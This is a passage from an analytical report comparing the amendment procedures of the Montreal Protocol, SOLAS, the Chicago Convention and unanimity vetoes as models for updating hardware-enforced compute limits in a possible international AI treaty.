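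The Montreal Protocol is a weaker model on consensus and money. Its ozone fund moves money from rich countries to poor ones, which had more to lose from the cost of switching. In an AI treaty, the state most likely to resist a lower limit would be one of the richest, with the most chips and the most to gain from using them. Other states could hardly pay it enough to accept the limit. The ozone record also includes no case in which the parties imposed a costly limit on a leading power against its vote. The record supports using adjustments to update limits that the major powers broadly accept, but gives little reason to expect that they would obey a limit they had voted against.

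States may not fully observe a limit even when they all accept it. At the 2026 meeting, the parties discussed a continuing gap between states' reported emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, and the higher levels that scientists infer from the atmosphere. They asked for more analysis and encouraged states to share data voluntarily. Chips that enforce a limit could prevent this kind of gap, if nobody had tampered with them. The majority would then have much more power than it has under the Montreal Protocol.

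### Leaving the protocol

A party that cannot accept an adjustment can lawfully avoid it only by withdrawing from the protocol. Under article 19, a party may give notice of withdrawal at any time after it has been bound by the first CFC limits for four years. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary receives the notice, or later if the party prefers.

A state can usually avoid being bound by an adjustment it opposes if it gives notice of withdrawal when the adjustment is proposed, but it then has to decide to leave before it knows whether the proposal will pass. Suppose a state had objected to the HCFC figure agreed in Vienna on 7 December 1995. If it had given notice that day, it would have remained a party until December 1996, and the new figure, which took effect in August, would have bound it for four months. If it had given notice when the proposal came out, at least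 six months before the meeting, it could have left by June 1996, before the figure took effect.

Leaving also means giving up everything else in the treaty. The parties must ban trade in controlled substances with non-parties, so a withdrawing state would lose its lawful suppliers and customers among the parties. Withdrawal is therefore a poor way to object to a single adjustment, which probably explains some of the procedure's strength.

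### The 60 parties vote

In the earlier example of a proposal to lower the compute limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, A holds 45% of the computing capacity, B holds 25% and the other 58 parties together hold 30%. We now assume that A and B are among 25 richer parties and that the other 35 are developing countries.

The secretariat circulates the proposal, and the parties fail to reach consensus, so they vote. A votes no and the other 59 vote yes. The proposal needs 40 votes overall, including at least 13 from the richer group and 18 from the developing countries, and it easily passes all three tests. Six months after the depositary's notice, the limit of 10^24 FLOP applies to A as well as everyone else. The new limit covers 100% of the parties' computing capacity, compared with 55% if the change had been an amendment that A declined to ratify.

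If B also votes no, the proposal still passes by 58 votes to 2, although A and B together hold 70% of the capacity. Under the original 1987 rule, with computing capacity in place of chemical consumption, the proposal would have failed because its 58 supporters hold only 30%, less than the required half. A alone could not have blocked it, because the other 59 parties hold 55%.

The current rule can produce even more lopsided results. Forty of the smaller states, which together hold about 21% of the capacity, could impose a limit on everyone else. Thirteen of the smaller states in the richer group, with less than 7% of the capacity, could block a limit that A and B both wanted. Counting states this way may be reasonable for a treaty on refrigerants, but A and B would be unlikely to join an AI treaty that did so unless they trusted the other parties a great deal or badly needed their cooperation.

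### The same rule in a chip

To reproduce this procedure, each chip would hold the public keys of all 60 parties in two lists, one for the richer group and one for the developing countries. It would accept a new compute limit after verifying at least 40 signatures, including at least 13 from the first list and 18 from the second. This is k-of-n approval with n = 60 and k = 40, plus a minimum for each group. A's chips would use the same test, so they would accept the update without A's signature.

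The match is not exact, because the treaty counts only the states that vote. If six parties missed the meeting, 36 votes would be enough to reach two thirds, but the chips would still need 40 signatures, so an absent state would in effect vote no. The parties could avoid this by giving the secretariat a single key to sign every update that passed a vote. The chips would then follow the treaty's result exactly, but anyone who stole the key or put enough pressure on the secretariat could change the limit worldwide.

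A could also accept an update without installing it. The update would bind A in practice only if A's chips needed licences that expire and that A could not issue itself. If A could issue them, it could keep renewing the licences for the old version. The six-month delay is easy to copy, because licences would begin to require the new version on the date the adjustment enters into force.

Chips could also reflect the division between adjustments and amendments. The 40 signatures would be enough to change the compute limit, perhaps only within a fixed range, but a new kind of rule would need the signature of the state where the chip is located. State A could then refuse a permitted-use rule for its own chips but not a lower compute limit.

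Nobody seems to have proposed this full configuration. Petrie and Aarne come closest by suggesting that a smaller majority could change a value within a preset range, but they do not divide the signers into groups of states with separate majorities. Their starting arrangement requires every approver to sign, so A could block the update alone if it were an approver.

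## Silence as acceptance: the ship safety convention SOLAS

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, SOLAS lets a state opt out of a change to the technical rules, but only if it objects before a deadline. Governments chose this procedure because the previous convention, which required states to accept amendments explicitly, had proved impossible to amend in practice.

### Why the old procedure failed

Governments adopted the previous ship safety convention on 17 June 1960, and it entered into force on 26 May 1965, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, an online collection of treaty texts. None of the six sets of amendments they adopted from 1966 to 1973 received acceptance from the required two thirds of the parties.

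The amendments were probably delayed mainly because ministries had more urgent work, not because governments opposed them. In 1974 governments wrote a completely new convention that, according to IMO, incorporated all six sets of amendments. They would hardly have done this if many of them had disliked the changes.

Bringing a new treaty into force was also slow. Article X of the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1974) required 25 parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, and the convention entered into force only on 25 May 1980. By then, the 1966 amendments had been pending for more than thirteen years. Article VIII of the new convention contains a different amendment procedure to prevent such delays.

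### How article VIII works

A government that wants to amend SOLAS sends its proposal to IMO's Secretary-General, who circulates it at least six months before IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties to SOLAS, including those that are not IMO members, may take part in this expanded committee. Adoption requires two thirds of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present. SOLAS had 162 parties in May 2016, so if 54 had attended and all had voted, 36 votes would have been enough.

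The Secretary-General then sends the amendment to all parties, which have two years to object unless the committee, again by a two-thirds vote, sets a different period of at least one year. The amendment counts as accepted unless more than a third of the parties object in that time, or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure based on ships' internal volume. If either happens, the amendment fails for everyone. With 162 parties, stopping an amendment by number alone would have taken 55 objections, even if only 36 governments had voted for it.

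An amendment enters into force six months after acceptance for all parties except those that objected in time and have not withdrawn their objection. According to the text in i-law, an objection must be in writing but need not include reasons. A party that has missed the deadline can exempt itself for up to a year if it gives notice before the amendment enters into force. The committee may allow a longer exemption when it adopts the amendment. A state that joins SOLAS after an amendment is considered accepted joins the convention as amended, so it cannot object to earlier changes.

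The shortest route from proposal to entry into force therefore takes about two years: six months' notice, a year for objections and another six months. IMO says amendments usually take 18 to 24 months to enter into force. For example, a resolution in a UK government treaty paper (2020) changes the code for life-saving appliances such as lifeboats. The committee set 1 July 2015 for its acceptance and 1 January 2016 for its entry into force.

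Changes to the convention's articles or to chapter I of its annex, which contains the general provisions, still need explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and they bind only the states that accept them. Article VIII, which sets the thresholds for tacit acceptance, is one of those articles, so the parties cannot use tacit acceptance to lower them. A chip whose signers can vote to change their own quorum would lack this protection unless its designers added it.

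The parties can use tacit acceptance to amend all other chapters, and even to add new ones. i-law lists two new chapters adopted in 2014, including chapter XIV on ships in polar waters. Tacit acceptance can therefore change more than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, which cannot bring a new substance under control. One of the issues in the dispute over IMO's Net-Zero Framework, a plan to put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, is how much more tacit acceptance should be able to change.

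### The security code of 2002

The International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code shows how quickly the procedure can work when governments are in a hurry. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted ships and ports to have security plans and trained security officers. In December 2002, a conference of the SOLAS parties adopted the code and a new chapter of the annex that made it compulsory. Article VIII allows a conference to amend the convention in place of the committee, and the same rules on silence apply unless the conference decides otherwise.

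| Step | What article VIII requires | ISPS Code |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Two thirds of the parties present and voting | 12 December 2002 |
| End of the period for objections | At least one year after the parties receive notice | 1 January 2004 |
| Entry into force | Six months after acceptance | 1 July 2004 |
| End of any temporary exemption | Normally no more than one year after entry into force | 1 July 2005 at the latest |

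The conference chose almost the shortest period the convention allows. To give governments a full year, IMO had to send out the text by 1 January 2003, less than three weeks after its adoption. The whole process took under 19 months.

### Silence and indifference

Most governments have no strong view on most technical changes. A landlocked country with a few ships may not care how lifeboats are tested, so its officials have little reason to prepare papers on the subject. Tacit acceptance lets a change go ahead without any action from them, while a government that objects to the change can opt out of it by sending a letter.

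Suppose 35 of 60 parties support an amendment, 20 are indifferent and do nothing, and 5 oppose it. Under the 1960 rule, it fails because it needs 40 acceptances and gets 35, so the 20 indifferent governments block it without intending to. Under the Montreal rule, if those 20 abstained, it would pass by 35 to 5 and bind all 60, provided it also had a majority in each group of countries. Under SOLAS, the five opponents object, and the amendment binds only the other 55. Of the procedures discussed so far, only SOLAS gives both the supporters and the opponents what they want.

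The thresholds also protect the states that accept an amendment. A safety rule usually costs money, and shipowners who follow it must compete with those who do not. An amendment fails if the objectors hold half of the world's tonnage, so the remaining states never have to apply a rule that most of their competitors have refused.

Silence can mean that a government has not read the amendment, which is a real weakness of the procedure, particularly for small states. ELAC (2023), a research institute at the University of Oxford, finds that the states accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice without substantive reservations tend to be smaller and in the Global South. It suggests that some may lack the legal resources to work out which reservations they need. The same shortage could keep a government from objecting to an amendment that harms it. Under SOLAS, such a government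 still has some protection in practice because it enforces the rules on its own ships and can do so slowly. If chips enforced the rule, the amendment could affect the country immediately.

### How far states follow a default

The best evidence on how defaults affect states comes from a different part of treaty law. In *Treaty Options*, Galbraith (2013) examined clauses that let states vary how far they commit to a treaty. For example, many treaties allow one party to take another to the International Court of Justice over a dispute about the treaty. Some apply this to every party that does not opt out when it joins, while others apply it only to parties that opt in through a separate declaration.

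A state has the same two options under either clause, but the results differ greatly. According to ELAC's summary of her figures, an average of about 20% of parties use an opt-out clause, which leaves 80% under the court's jurisdiction, while only about 5% use an opt-in clause. Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* notes that only the Netherlands had opted in under the United Nations climate convention. ELAC counts four of 34 states under a 1998 protocol on heavy metals. Three of the 181 parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention have accepted its similar clause for compulsory arbitration.

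If the 60 parties in the AI example behaved like this, a change would bind 48 of them when silence meant acceptance and only 3 when it meant refusal. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the default, because opt-in clauses are mostly in environmental treaties, while opt-out clauses are common in treaties on crime, drugs and human rights. ELAC suggests other reasons why states might avoid courts in environmental disputes, such as the complicated scientific evidence and the cost of complying with a judgment. A proper test would offer the same treaty to some states with an opt-in clause and to others with an opt-out clause, but nobody has done this.

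Inertia also cannot explain everything. A state has to act to join a separate optional protocol, just as it does to use an opt-in clause. Yet 70 states, more than a third of the world's total, had joined the protocol that gives the court jurisdiction over disputes about diplomatic relations. Galbraith's explanation, in line with findings from behavioural economics, is that framing affects the choice. People tend to favour whatever appears to be the status quo, and governments may do the same. A simpler explanation is that every formal declaration takes officials' time. Either would help tacit acceptance. Hyvarinen reports that Galbraith advises negotiators who want robust treaties to avoid opt-in clauses and use opt-out clauses where they can.

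The averages also do not show which states opt out. The United States and China almost always do, according to ELAC, and so do India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. A default mainly influences states that do not care much. A leading AI power would notice a proposal to cut its computing limit to a tenth and would have lawyers ready to object. Galbraith's figures are therefore a reason to expect broad participation among smaller states, but they are weak evidence of how the few states that own most of the chips would act.

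### Objections and port inspections

Objections to SOLAS amendments seem to be rare, and no amendment appears to have failed because of them. i-law lists an entry-into-force date for each of nine sets of amendments adopted between 2014 and May 2018. Some states may still have objected, since a few objections exempt only the states that make them, but they evidently never came close to blocking an amendment.

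The same list shows that the procedure sometimes takes much longer than IMO's usual figure. The amendments of May 2016, November 2016, June 2017 and May 2018 all entered into force on 1 January 2020, so the earliest took more than three and a half years. Bringing changes into force together is presumably easier for shipbuilders and owners.

One reason for the lack of objections may be that governments settle their differences before the committee adopts an amendment. Another may be that objecting can make a state's ship certificates less useful abroad. These certificates show that a ship meets the convention's standards, and foreign ports normally accept them. Once a state has objected to an amendment, however, governments that accepted it no longer have to honour that state's certificates on the matter the amendment covers.

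Suppose a state objects to a new standard for lifeboats. When one of its ships enters a foreign port, the authorities must still accept the ship's certificates for radio equipment, but not for lifeboats. If port officers have clear grounds to believe that a ship's condition does not match its certificate, SOLAS also lets them hold the ship until it can sail without danger to the people on board. A delay in port can cost the owner a lot of money, so the owner may well buy the new lifeboats anyway. The state is not bound by the amendment, but its ships can avoid the risk of being held under the new standard only by staying away from the ports of states that accepted it.

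A temporary exemption does not carry this risk, because other governments must keep honouring the certificates of a state that has exempted itself for a year. A government that needs more time therefore has good reason to ask for a delay rather than object outright.

Data centres do not travel, so if a state rejected a lower compute limit, foreign inspectors could not detain its chips the way they can detain a ship in port. Other states could put pressure on it in other ways, such as refusing to sell it new chips or banning the sale of models trained above the limit. But a state that makes its own chips and wants a powerful model for its own army would lose little from either. An AI treaty that copied article VIII would give states the same legal right to object as SOLAS does, but without the inspections that make objecting less useful.

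### The 60 parties and the deadline

We can apply article VIII to the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP by replacing tonnage with computing capacity. A has 45% of the capacity, B has 25% and the other 58 parties have about half a per cent each. The committee has adopted the lower limit, and the period for objections has begun. The limit fails if at least 21 of the 60 parties object, or if the objectors hold at least half of the capacity.

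| Who objects | Number of parties | Share of capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 45% | In force for 59 parties with 55% of the capacity |
| A and B | 2 | 70% | Fails for everyone |
| A and ten smaller states | 11 | About 50.2% | Fails for everyone |
| Twenty smaller states | 20 | About 10% | In force for 40 parties with about 90% of the capacity |
| Twenty-one smaller states | 21 | About 11% | Fails for everyone |

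If A alone objects, the new limit covers 55% of the capacity. Reaching the same coverage without A under the default rule would require all 59 other governments to ratify, but when silence counts as acceptance, they don't have to do anything. If only B and half of the smaller states ratified, the limit would cover just 40% under the default rule.

B again has to worry about restricting itself while A does not, but now it can block the change by objecting as well. Together the two hold 70% of the capacity, so the old limit would remain in force for everyone. The smaller states might prefer a lower limit for themselves, but they would have to agree on it separately. This power to block is an advantage for B over the default rule, under which it can refuse to ratify but cannot prevent the others from going ahead.

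The order of the objections also matters. The Secretary-General informs all parties of each objection and the date it arrived, so B can respond if A objects early. A would therefore do better to wait until the last day. B can protect itself by objecting first. If A then objects at the last minute, the two objections stop the amendment. If A stays silent, B's 25% is not enough to stop it, and B can withdraw its objection and apply the new limit together with A. If A objects on the last day and B misses the deadline, B could still exempt itself for a year, but after that the lower limit would bind B and not A.

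Capacity would be harder to count than tonnage. Ships are large, and states keep public registers of them, while a government could hide a data centre, or exaggerate its size to gain a veto. In a close case, such as A with ten small allies, an error of less than one percentage point would change the result. The drafters would also have to decide which state to credit when a company from one state builds a data centre in another. SOLAS counts a ship for the state whose flag it flies, even if the owner lives elsewhere. An equivalent rule for AI might count chips for the state where they are, which would give some influence to states that host data centres for foreign companies.

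SOLAS measures the objectors' fleets as a share of world tonnage, which includes ships of states outside the convention. Under the same rule, if non-parties held a fifth of the world's computing capacity, A's share would fall from 45% to 36%, and A and B together would have 56%. They could still block the change, but without B, A would need many more small allies.

### Silence in a chip

Nobody seems to have proposed tacit acceptance for chip rules. The designs by Petrie and Aarne require signatures, a form of explicit acceptance, so they have the same weakness as the 1960 convention, where an official who forgets to sign has the same effect as one who refuses.

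Reversing the default would be difficult because a chip can check a signature it receives but can't directly check that no one has signed an objection. If chips accepted an update unless they received enough signed objections from states, a data centre owner who wanted the update could keep the objections from reaching the chips. An international secretariat would have to count the objections after the deadline and sign the result. As with a Montreal vote, the chips would then depend on the honesty of whoever held the secretariat's signing key. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring several independent officials to sign the count.

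The chips would also have to treat objectors differently. A's chips would need licences that still allow 10^25 FLOP, while everyone else's would require the version with the lower limit. Any chips A sold to another party would have to lose the exemption. A temporary exemption would be easier to build, since a licence could allow the old limit until a fixed date.

SOLAS also protects existing ships by applying structural amendments only to ships whose construction begins on or after the date the amendment enters into force, unless the amendment expressly provides otherwise. A rule requiring a stronger tamper-proof enclosure for chips would probably need a similar exception, but a new compute limit would not, because an update can change the limit on old chips as easily as on new ones.

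An AI treaty would need a much shorter timetable. If training computation keeps doubling about every six months, it would grow sixteenfold in the two years that a SOLAS amendment takes at minimum. The treaty could allow 90 days for objections, as the nuclear test ban treaty does for technical changes. But the less time governments have, the harder it is to treat their silence as consent, especially when a small ministry has to judge a technical file it did not write.

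## Common standards with notified differences: civil aviation

Civil aviation is more permissive than SOLAS, under which a state that wants to stay out of a change must object before a deadline. A state may depart from an international aviation standard at any time without anyone's approval, but it must notify ICAO, which tells all other states.

The procedure comes from the Chicago Convention of 1944, which covers only civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes aircraft used in military, customs and police services, and article 89 preserves states' freedom of action during a war or a declared national emergency. An AI treaty that copied these exceptions would almost certainly lose much of its value, because a compute limit that exempted military laboratories would not cover some of the training that other states fear most.

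### How the Council adopts a standard

Article 37 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944, as printed by the Supreme Court of the Philippines) commits every state to seek the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in its aviation rules. For this purpose, under Article 54, the ICAO Council adopts standards on subjects such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control, and publishes them as annexes to the convention. An expert body, the Air Navigation Commission, recommends changes to the annexes.

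Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the Council to adopt an annex, which is 24 of 36 votes according to Polkowska's (2026) study of ICAO's law-making, *Struktura, kompetencje i działalność prawotwórcza Organizacji Międzynarodowego Lotnictwa Cywilnego*. ICAO has 193 member states, so about an eighth of them can adopt a standard for all. The Assembly of all members elects the Council every three years and must give adequate representation to the states most important in air transport, so the leading aviation powers can expect seats, but they have no veto. Unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the Council does vote, and Polkowska writes that it adopts standards unanimously only in exceptional cases.

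The Council then sends the text to all members. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of members register their disapproval. A majority appears never to have done so. At least 97 states would have to register disapproval, and ICAO does not count silence as disapproval.

A recent change to Annex 11, on air traffic services, shows how unlikely such a majority is. According to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 54 to Annex 11* (2025), a letter to member states, 74 states had replied by the commission's final review of the draft. Even if all 74 had opposed the change and later registered their disapproval, they would have been 23 short of a majority.

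The table compares this amendment with an earlier one to Annex 14, on aerodromes, using dates from training slides by ICAO (2025).

| Step | Annex 14, amendment 17 | Annex 11, amendment 54 |
|---|---|---|
| The Council adopts the amendment | 7 March 2022 | 2 April 2025 |
| ICAO writes to the member states | 30 March 2022 | 17 April 2025 |
| Disapproval closes and the amendment takes effect | 18 July 2022 | 4 August 2025 |
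| ICAO's deadline for notices of difference | 3 October 2022 | 27 October 2025 |
| States are expected to apply the amendment | 3 November 2022 | 27 November 2025 |

Both took just under eight months from adoption to application, about as long as an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. But preparation took much longer. The Air Navigation Commission first reviewed the Annex 11 amendment in November 2022, three years before states had to apply it, even though it mainly clarified who is responsible for weather information and would cost governments very little.

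Changing the convention itself is even slower. Article 94 requires a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by at least two thirds of the members. According to ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026), an amendment signed in October 2016 to enlarge the Council from 36 to 40 members met its legal requirements only in June 2026. The previous enlargement, from 33 to 36, was one of four amendments not yet in force when ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) went to print. ICAO (2025) calls its treaty-making "exceedingly slow" and finds that states and industry are looking for alternatives.

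An amendment to the main text binds only the states that ratify it, but the Assembly may decide that a state which fails to ratify by a given date ceases to be a member. A state that declines a change to an annex doesn't face this risk.

### What a state must report

Article 38 requires a state that departs from a standard to notify ICAO immediately. When the Council amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has 60 days from adoption to give notice or explain what it plans to do. In practice, ICAO allows more time. For the Annex 11 amendment, the 60 days ended on 1 June 2025, but ICAO asked for notices by 27 October.

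Voting against a new or amended standard, or registering disapproval of it, does not count as notifying a difference, so a state in the minority must still file one to keep its own rule. A state that supported the standard may also file a difference, for example because its parliament has not yet changed the law. ICAO describes standards as having "conditional binding force" because they bind a state only to the extent that it has not notified a difference.

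The duty to notify under article 38 applies to standards but not to recommended practices, which the annexes also contain. ICAO's first Assembly defined a standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for the safety or regularity of international flights, and a recommended practice as one whose uniform application is desirable. States undertake to conform to standards and to try to conform to recommended practices. The Assembly has urged them to report departures from recommended practices too.

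ICAO sorts differences into three categories. In category A, the national rule is stricter than the standard. In category B, the state pursues the same aim by other means or has a rule of a different character. In category C, the national rule is less protective, or the state has not fully implemented the standard. The notice must describe the difference, explain why it exists and give any date by which the state expects to comply. A state must also report any definition that differs from ICAO's, because redefining one term can change every standard that contains it.

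The right to differ under Article 38 goes further than the right to object under SOLAS. A state that objects to a SOLAS amendment stays bound by the old rule. Article 38 does not tie a state to the old rule and also applies to standards that have been in force for years, so a state could adopt a weaker rule than any ICAO has approved.

### Where the freedom to differ ends

States that want their aircraft to fly abroad have a strong reason to follow the standards. Under article 33, a state must recognise another state's certificates for aircraft and crew if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If those requirements are weaker, it may refuse to recognise the certificates.

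Articles 39 and 40 set rules for individual aircraft. If a state certifies an airliner that fails an international standard for fire protection, for example, the aircraft's certificate must list every respect in which it falls short, and the aircraft may fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. The same rule applies to pilots who do not fully meet the standard for their licence. The airliner can still fly at home, so the restriction matters much more to an owner with many international routes than to one with none.

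Within its own territory, a state need only keep its rules of the air, which govern how aircraft fly and manoeuvre, as close as possible to the international ones. Over the high seas, article 12 makes the international rules apply with no freedom to differ, because no state controls that airspace and two aircraft approaching each other must both know which way to turn.

### How complete the notices are

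ICAO reports that, as of 2024, 188 states had notified differences through its electronic filing system, or 97% of the current membership. A state that filed a single notice years ago counts the same in this figure as one that updates its entries every month. There seems to be no public figure for the total number of differences or for how many go unreported. The database is on a restricted website that member states can consult.

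The European Union gives some idea of how common differences are. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) lists 13 amendments that went before the ICAO Council in March 2024, and EU law differed from 10 of them. At least some of the differences were temporary, because the EU had not finished changing its own rules in time. In two of the ten cases, the EU approved its notices of difference three weeks after the amendments began to apply. Poorer states are probably late more often, since the EU has its own aviation safety agency and was still late.

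ICAO's Assembly and Council have repeatedly found that notices of differences are neither timely nor current enough, according to ICAO's guidance on them. Its slides mention shortages of money, staff, training and access to technology. Even European governments have practical difficulties. ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025) describes a workshop where officials from 15 states discussed how to identify differences when several national agencies share responsibility for the rules.

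Audits provide better evidence about compliance, though they do not measure how many differences states fail to report. ICAO (2025) told its Assembly that the 187 audited states had an average safety oversight score of 67.71% at the end of 2024. Auditors mark each state satisfactory or unsatisfactory on a long list of questions, including questions about its laws, its inspectors and how it deals with known problems. Some scores may be old, because ICAO carried out only 36 full safety audits from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, auditing all 187 states again would take more than 15 years, although smaller reviews update some results sooner.

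A separate programme audits security at airports and airlines. Its indicator of compliance with the security standards stood at 70.65%, which suggests that states do not fully meet a large share of them. States asked to postpone about 30% of these audits. ICAO complains that many requests come so late that it cannot audit another state instead.

Flying has become much safer despite these gaps. According to ICAO, the number of fatal accidents has fallen since the late 1990s, even though traffic has grown. ICAO partly credits its audits, along with other efforts by states and the industry, but its comparison cannot separate their effects. Aviation shows at least that an industry can have a good safety record even with many departures from its common standards.

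### What the procedure offers an AI treaty

A state that joins such a system keeps legal control of its own rules, because a foreign majority cannot force a new compute limit on it. It therefore has less reason to stay out of the treaty or to weaken every proposal. The council can adopt the limit its experts recommend, and states that cannot accept it must say so openly. Their rivals learn which states have departed from the limit, by how much and for how long, and can decide how to respond.

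The ICAO system's main weakness is that it depends on governments to notice and report their own differences. Chips could also correct this, because a chip that attests to its ruleset version would reveal a departure that its government had failed to report.

Suppose the 60 parties elect a council of 12, roughly the same proportion as in ICAO. A and B both have seats. The council adopts the new limit of 10^24 FLOP by 11 votes to 1, with A against. Blocking the limit would now take disapprovals from 31 parties, but only A registers one. A then files a difference and keeps the limit of 10^25.

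If only A files a difference, the new limit covers 55% of the parties' computing capacity, the same as when only A objects under tacit acceptance. If B also files one, coverage falls to 30%. Under the SOLAS rule, A and B together could have stopped the limit for everyone, but here it remains in force for the other 58 parties. Those parties may also file differences, so the limit could remain the official standard long after it stopped applying to most of the capacity.

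A's losses from filing the difference depend on what the other states refuse to recognise. Suppose a company in A trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the new limit. Under a rule like articles 39 and 40, the model's certificate would have to state that the training exceeded the limit, and each of the other 59 parties could decide whether to let the company sell or run the model on its territory. The company could not do the same training on chips in those countries, because the ruleset there would block it.

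Other states could refuse A's certificates even for smaller models within the new limit, such as one trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, because recognition under article 33 depends on the requirements under which a certificate was issued. It would be more sensible to recognise such models one by one, using signed evidence from the chips of how much computation was used to train each.

The parties could also copy the rule for the high seas. If they built a joint data centre, for example for medical research, the common ruleset could apply there without differences. Party A could use the centre only on the same terms as everyone else, whatever it allowed at home.

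*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) takes ICAO as a model and proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, for meeting common standards of AI oversight. States could ban imports of goods made with the help of AI from uncertified jurisdictions. This resembles the recognition of aircraft certificates, but the pressure would extend to ordinary trade. Updates to the standards would also matter more, because a state that failed to adopt a new one could lose its certificate and part of its export market. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so, like the Chicago Convention, it leaves out military uses.

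### When one difference defeats the rule

The strongest reason to doubt this approach is that a dangerous AI system may not stay in the country that allowed it. Other states can keep a substandard airliner out of their airspace, and if it crashes, the harm is usually confined to people on board or near the crash. Refusing to certify an AI model offers much less protection. A state could use it for cyberattacks on countries that had banned it, or thieves could copy it and run it elsewhere. If the limit exists because a single model trained above it could cause a catastrophe, one state's notified difference is enough to defeat its purpose.

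The incentives to comply are also weaker for AI than for aviation. An airline whose fleet cannot land abroad loses most of its international business, but a government that wants a powerful model for its army or scientists may not need foreign recognition. Polkowska notes that ICAO can influence states but cannot make them act against their national interest, and a leading AI power may well consider its largest training runs a national interest.

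Notice still has some value, since other states would rather be told about A's training runs than discover them later. They could strengthen their defences, or file differences of their own to keep pace with A. The second response would bring back the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

The problem is harder with chips because the right to differ has to be built into them. Article 38 lets a state differ without anyone's permission, so A's chips would have to accept an exception signed by A alone. But A could then use its signature to raise the limit to 10^27 as well as to keep it at 10^25, unless the ruleset restricted exceptions to the previous limit. The chips could also require a second signature, from a registry that publishes each exception before signing it. That would prevent secret differences, but the registry could veto an exception by withholding its signature, a power ICAO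 does not have.

A treaty could avoid much of this by varying which differences it allows from each rule. States could depart freely from standards on reporting formats or inspector training, where this does little harm to others. For the compute limit, they could file only differences in ICAO's category A, which make the national rule stricter. A state could then lower its own limit to 5 × 10^23 but not keep 10^25.

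The definitions behind the limit would need the same protection. If a state counted each 8-bit operation at a tenth of the value set by the common standard, its chips could perform ten times as many of these operations while appearing to respect the limit. But with these restrictions, A would lose the freedom that drew it to the aviation model, and the parties would again have to decide whether they could bind A to a limit it had refused.

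## The signature of every major power

Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration for chip rules avoids binding a major power to a limit it has refused. Chips accept a new ruleset only if every member of a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, has signed it. Every ruleset expires after a set time, such as three months. If the approvers cannot agree on a new one, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the old one.

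The Charter of the United Nations gives the five permanent members of the Security Council a similar position, because no amendment takes effect until all five have ratified it. But when an amendment fails, the old text stays in force, whereas a chip ruleset expires unless someone renews it.

The United States and China are the most likely approvers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes a coalition, led by these two states, that would restrict the scale of AI training. They are still far from any such agreement, and neither of the AI agreements they reached in late 2026 limits computation. At a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Two months later, their presidents agreed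 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### Why major powers would want a veto

Whoever controls the rules on AI chips could use them for purposes other than safety. Aarne and Petrie want every new rule to require the signature of every approver, so that it can pass only when all the approvers agree that a risk justifies it. This makes it harder for one group to use updates for its own political goals. A larger and more varied set of approvers gives more protection.

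A voting system protects a state only if that state has enough votes to block an update. Otherwise the other states could write a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by that state. They might do this because of a political dispute, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee that rules will be neutral. For example, if only state A used chips with very fast connections between them, a limit on connection speed would formally apply to everyone but restrict only A.

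Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto in any voting system. Suppose the 60 parties share 100 votes in proportion to their computing capacity, and an update needs 67. A has 45 votes, more than the 34 it needs to block an update. B has only 25 and would need the help of about 18 small states. B would probably insist on raising the requirement to 76 votes, which would give it a veto too. The United States has similarly demanded explicit acceptance for the Net-Zero Framework at the IMO.

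A veto might also make war less likely, which is probably the most persuasive reason for having one. Aarne and Petrie worry that a militarily powerful state that was falling behind in AI might use its advantage before losing it. A lasting say over the rules would give such a state less reason to attack. They don't expect states to use their vetoes regularly, but a lagging state could threaten a veto to make the leading states slow down or share their technology.

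However, Aarne and Petrie recognise that letting a majority overrule a single state could prevent one country from becoming too powerful. If A were about to gain far more capable AI than anyone else, the other parties could restrict A's chips without its permission. States might accept this if they were sufficiently uncertain which of them would be outvoted. But A and B already know they hold most of the computing capacity, so the argument is more likely to persuade middle powers that don't expect to lead.

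Smaller states without a signature would have little reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they could form a bloc that acts as one approver. The bloc would need its own voting rule. With a simple majority, 30 of the 58 smaller states in the example, holding less than 16% of the capacity, could sign for the other 28. Ansari expects countries that import chips to object that enforcement through hardware concentrates control in the few countries that produce them. A shared signature would still partly answer that objection.

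### What a veto costs

If every approver must agree to a new restriction, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict it can be. For example, if the limit is 10^25 FLOP and three approvers would prefer 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 10^25, it stays at 10^25. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a lot of risk, and it slows negotiations.

If the limit had started at 10^24 instead, the approver that preferred 10^24 could block any increase, so the most cautious state would decide. Unanimity favours whichever rule is already in force. The Montreal Protocol's approach of starting with weak limits and strengthening them would therefore work badly with vetoes, and an AI treaty with vetoes might do better to start with strict limits.

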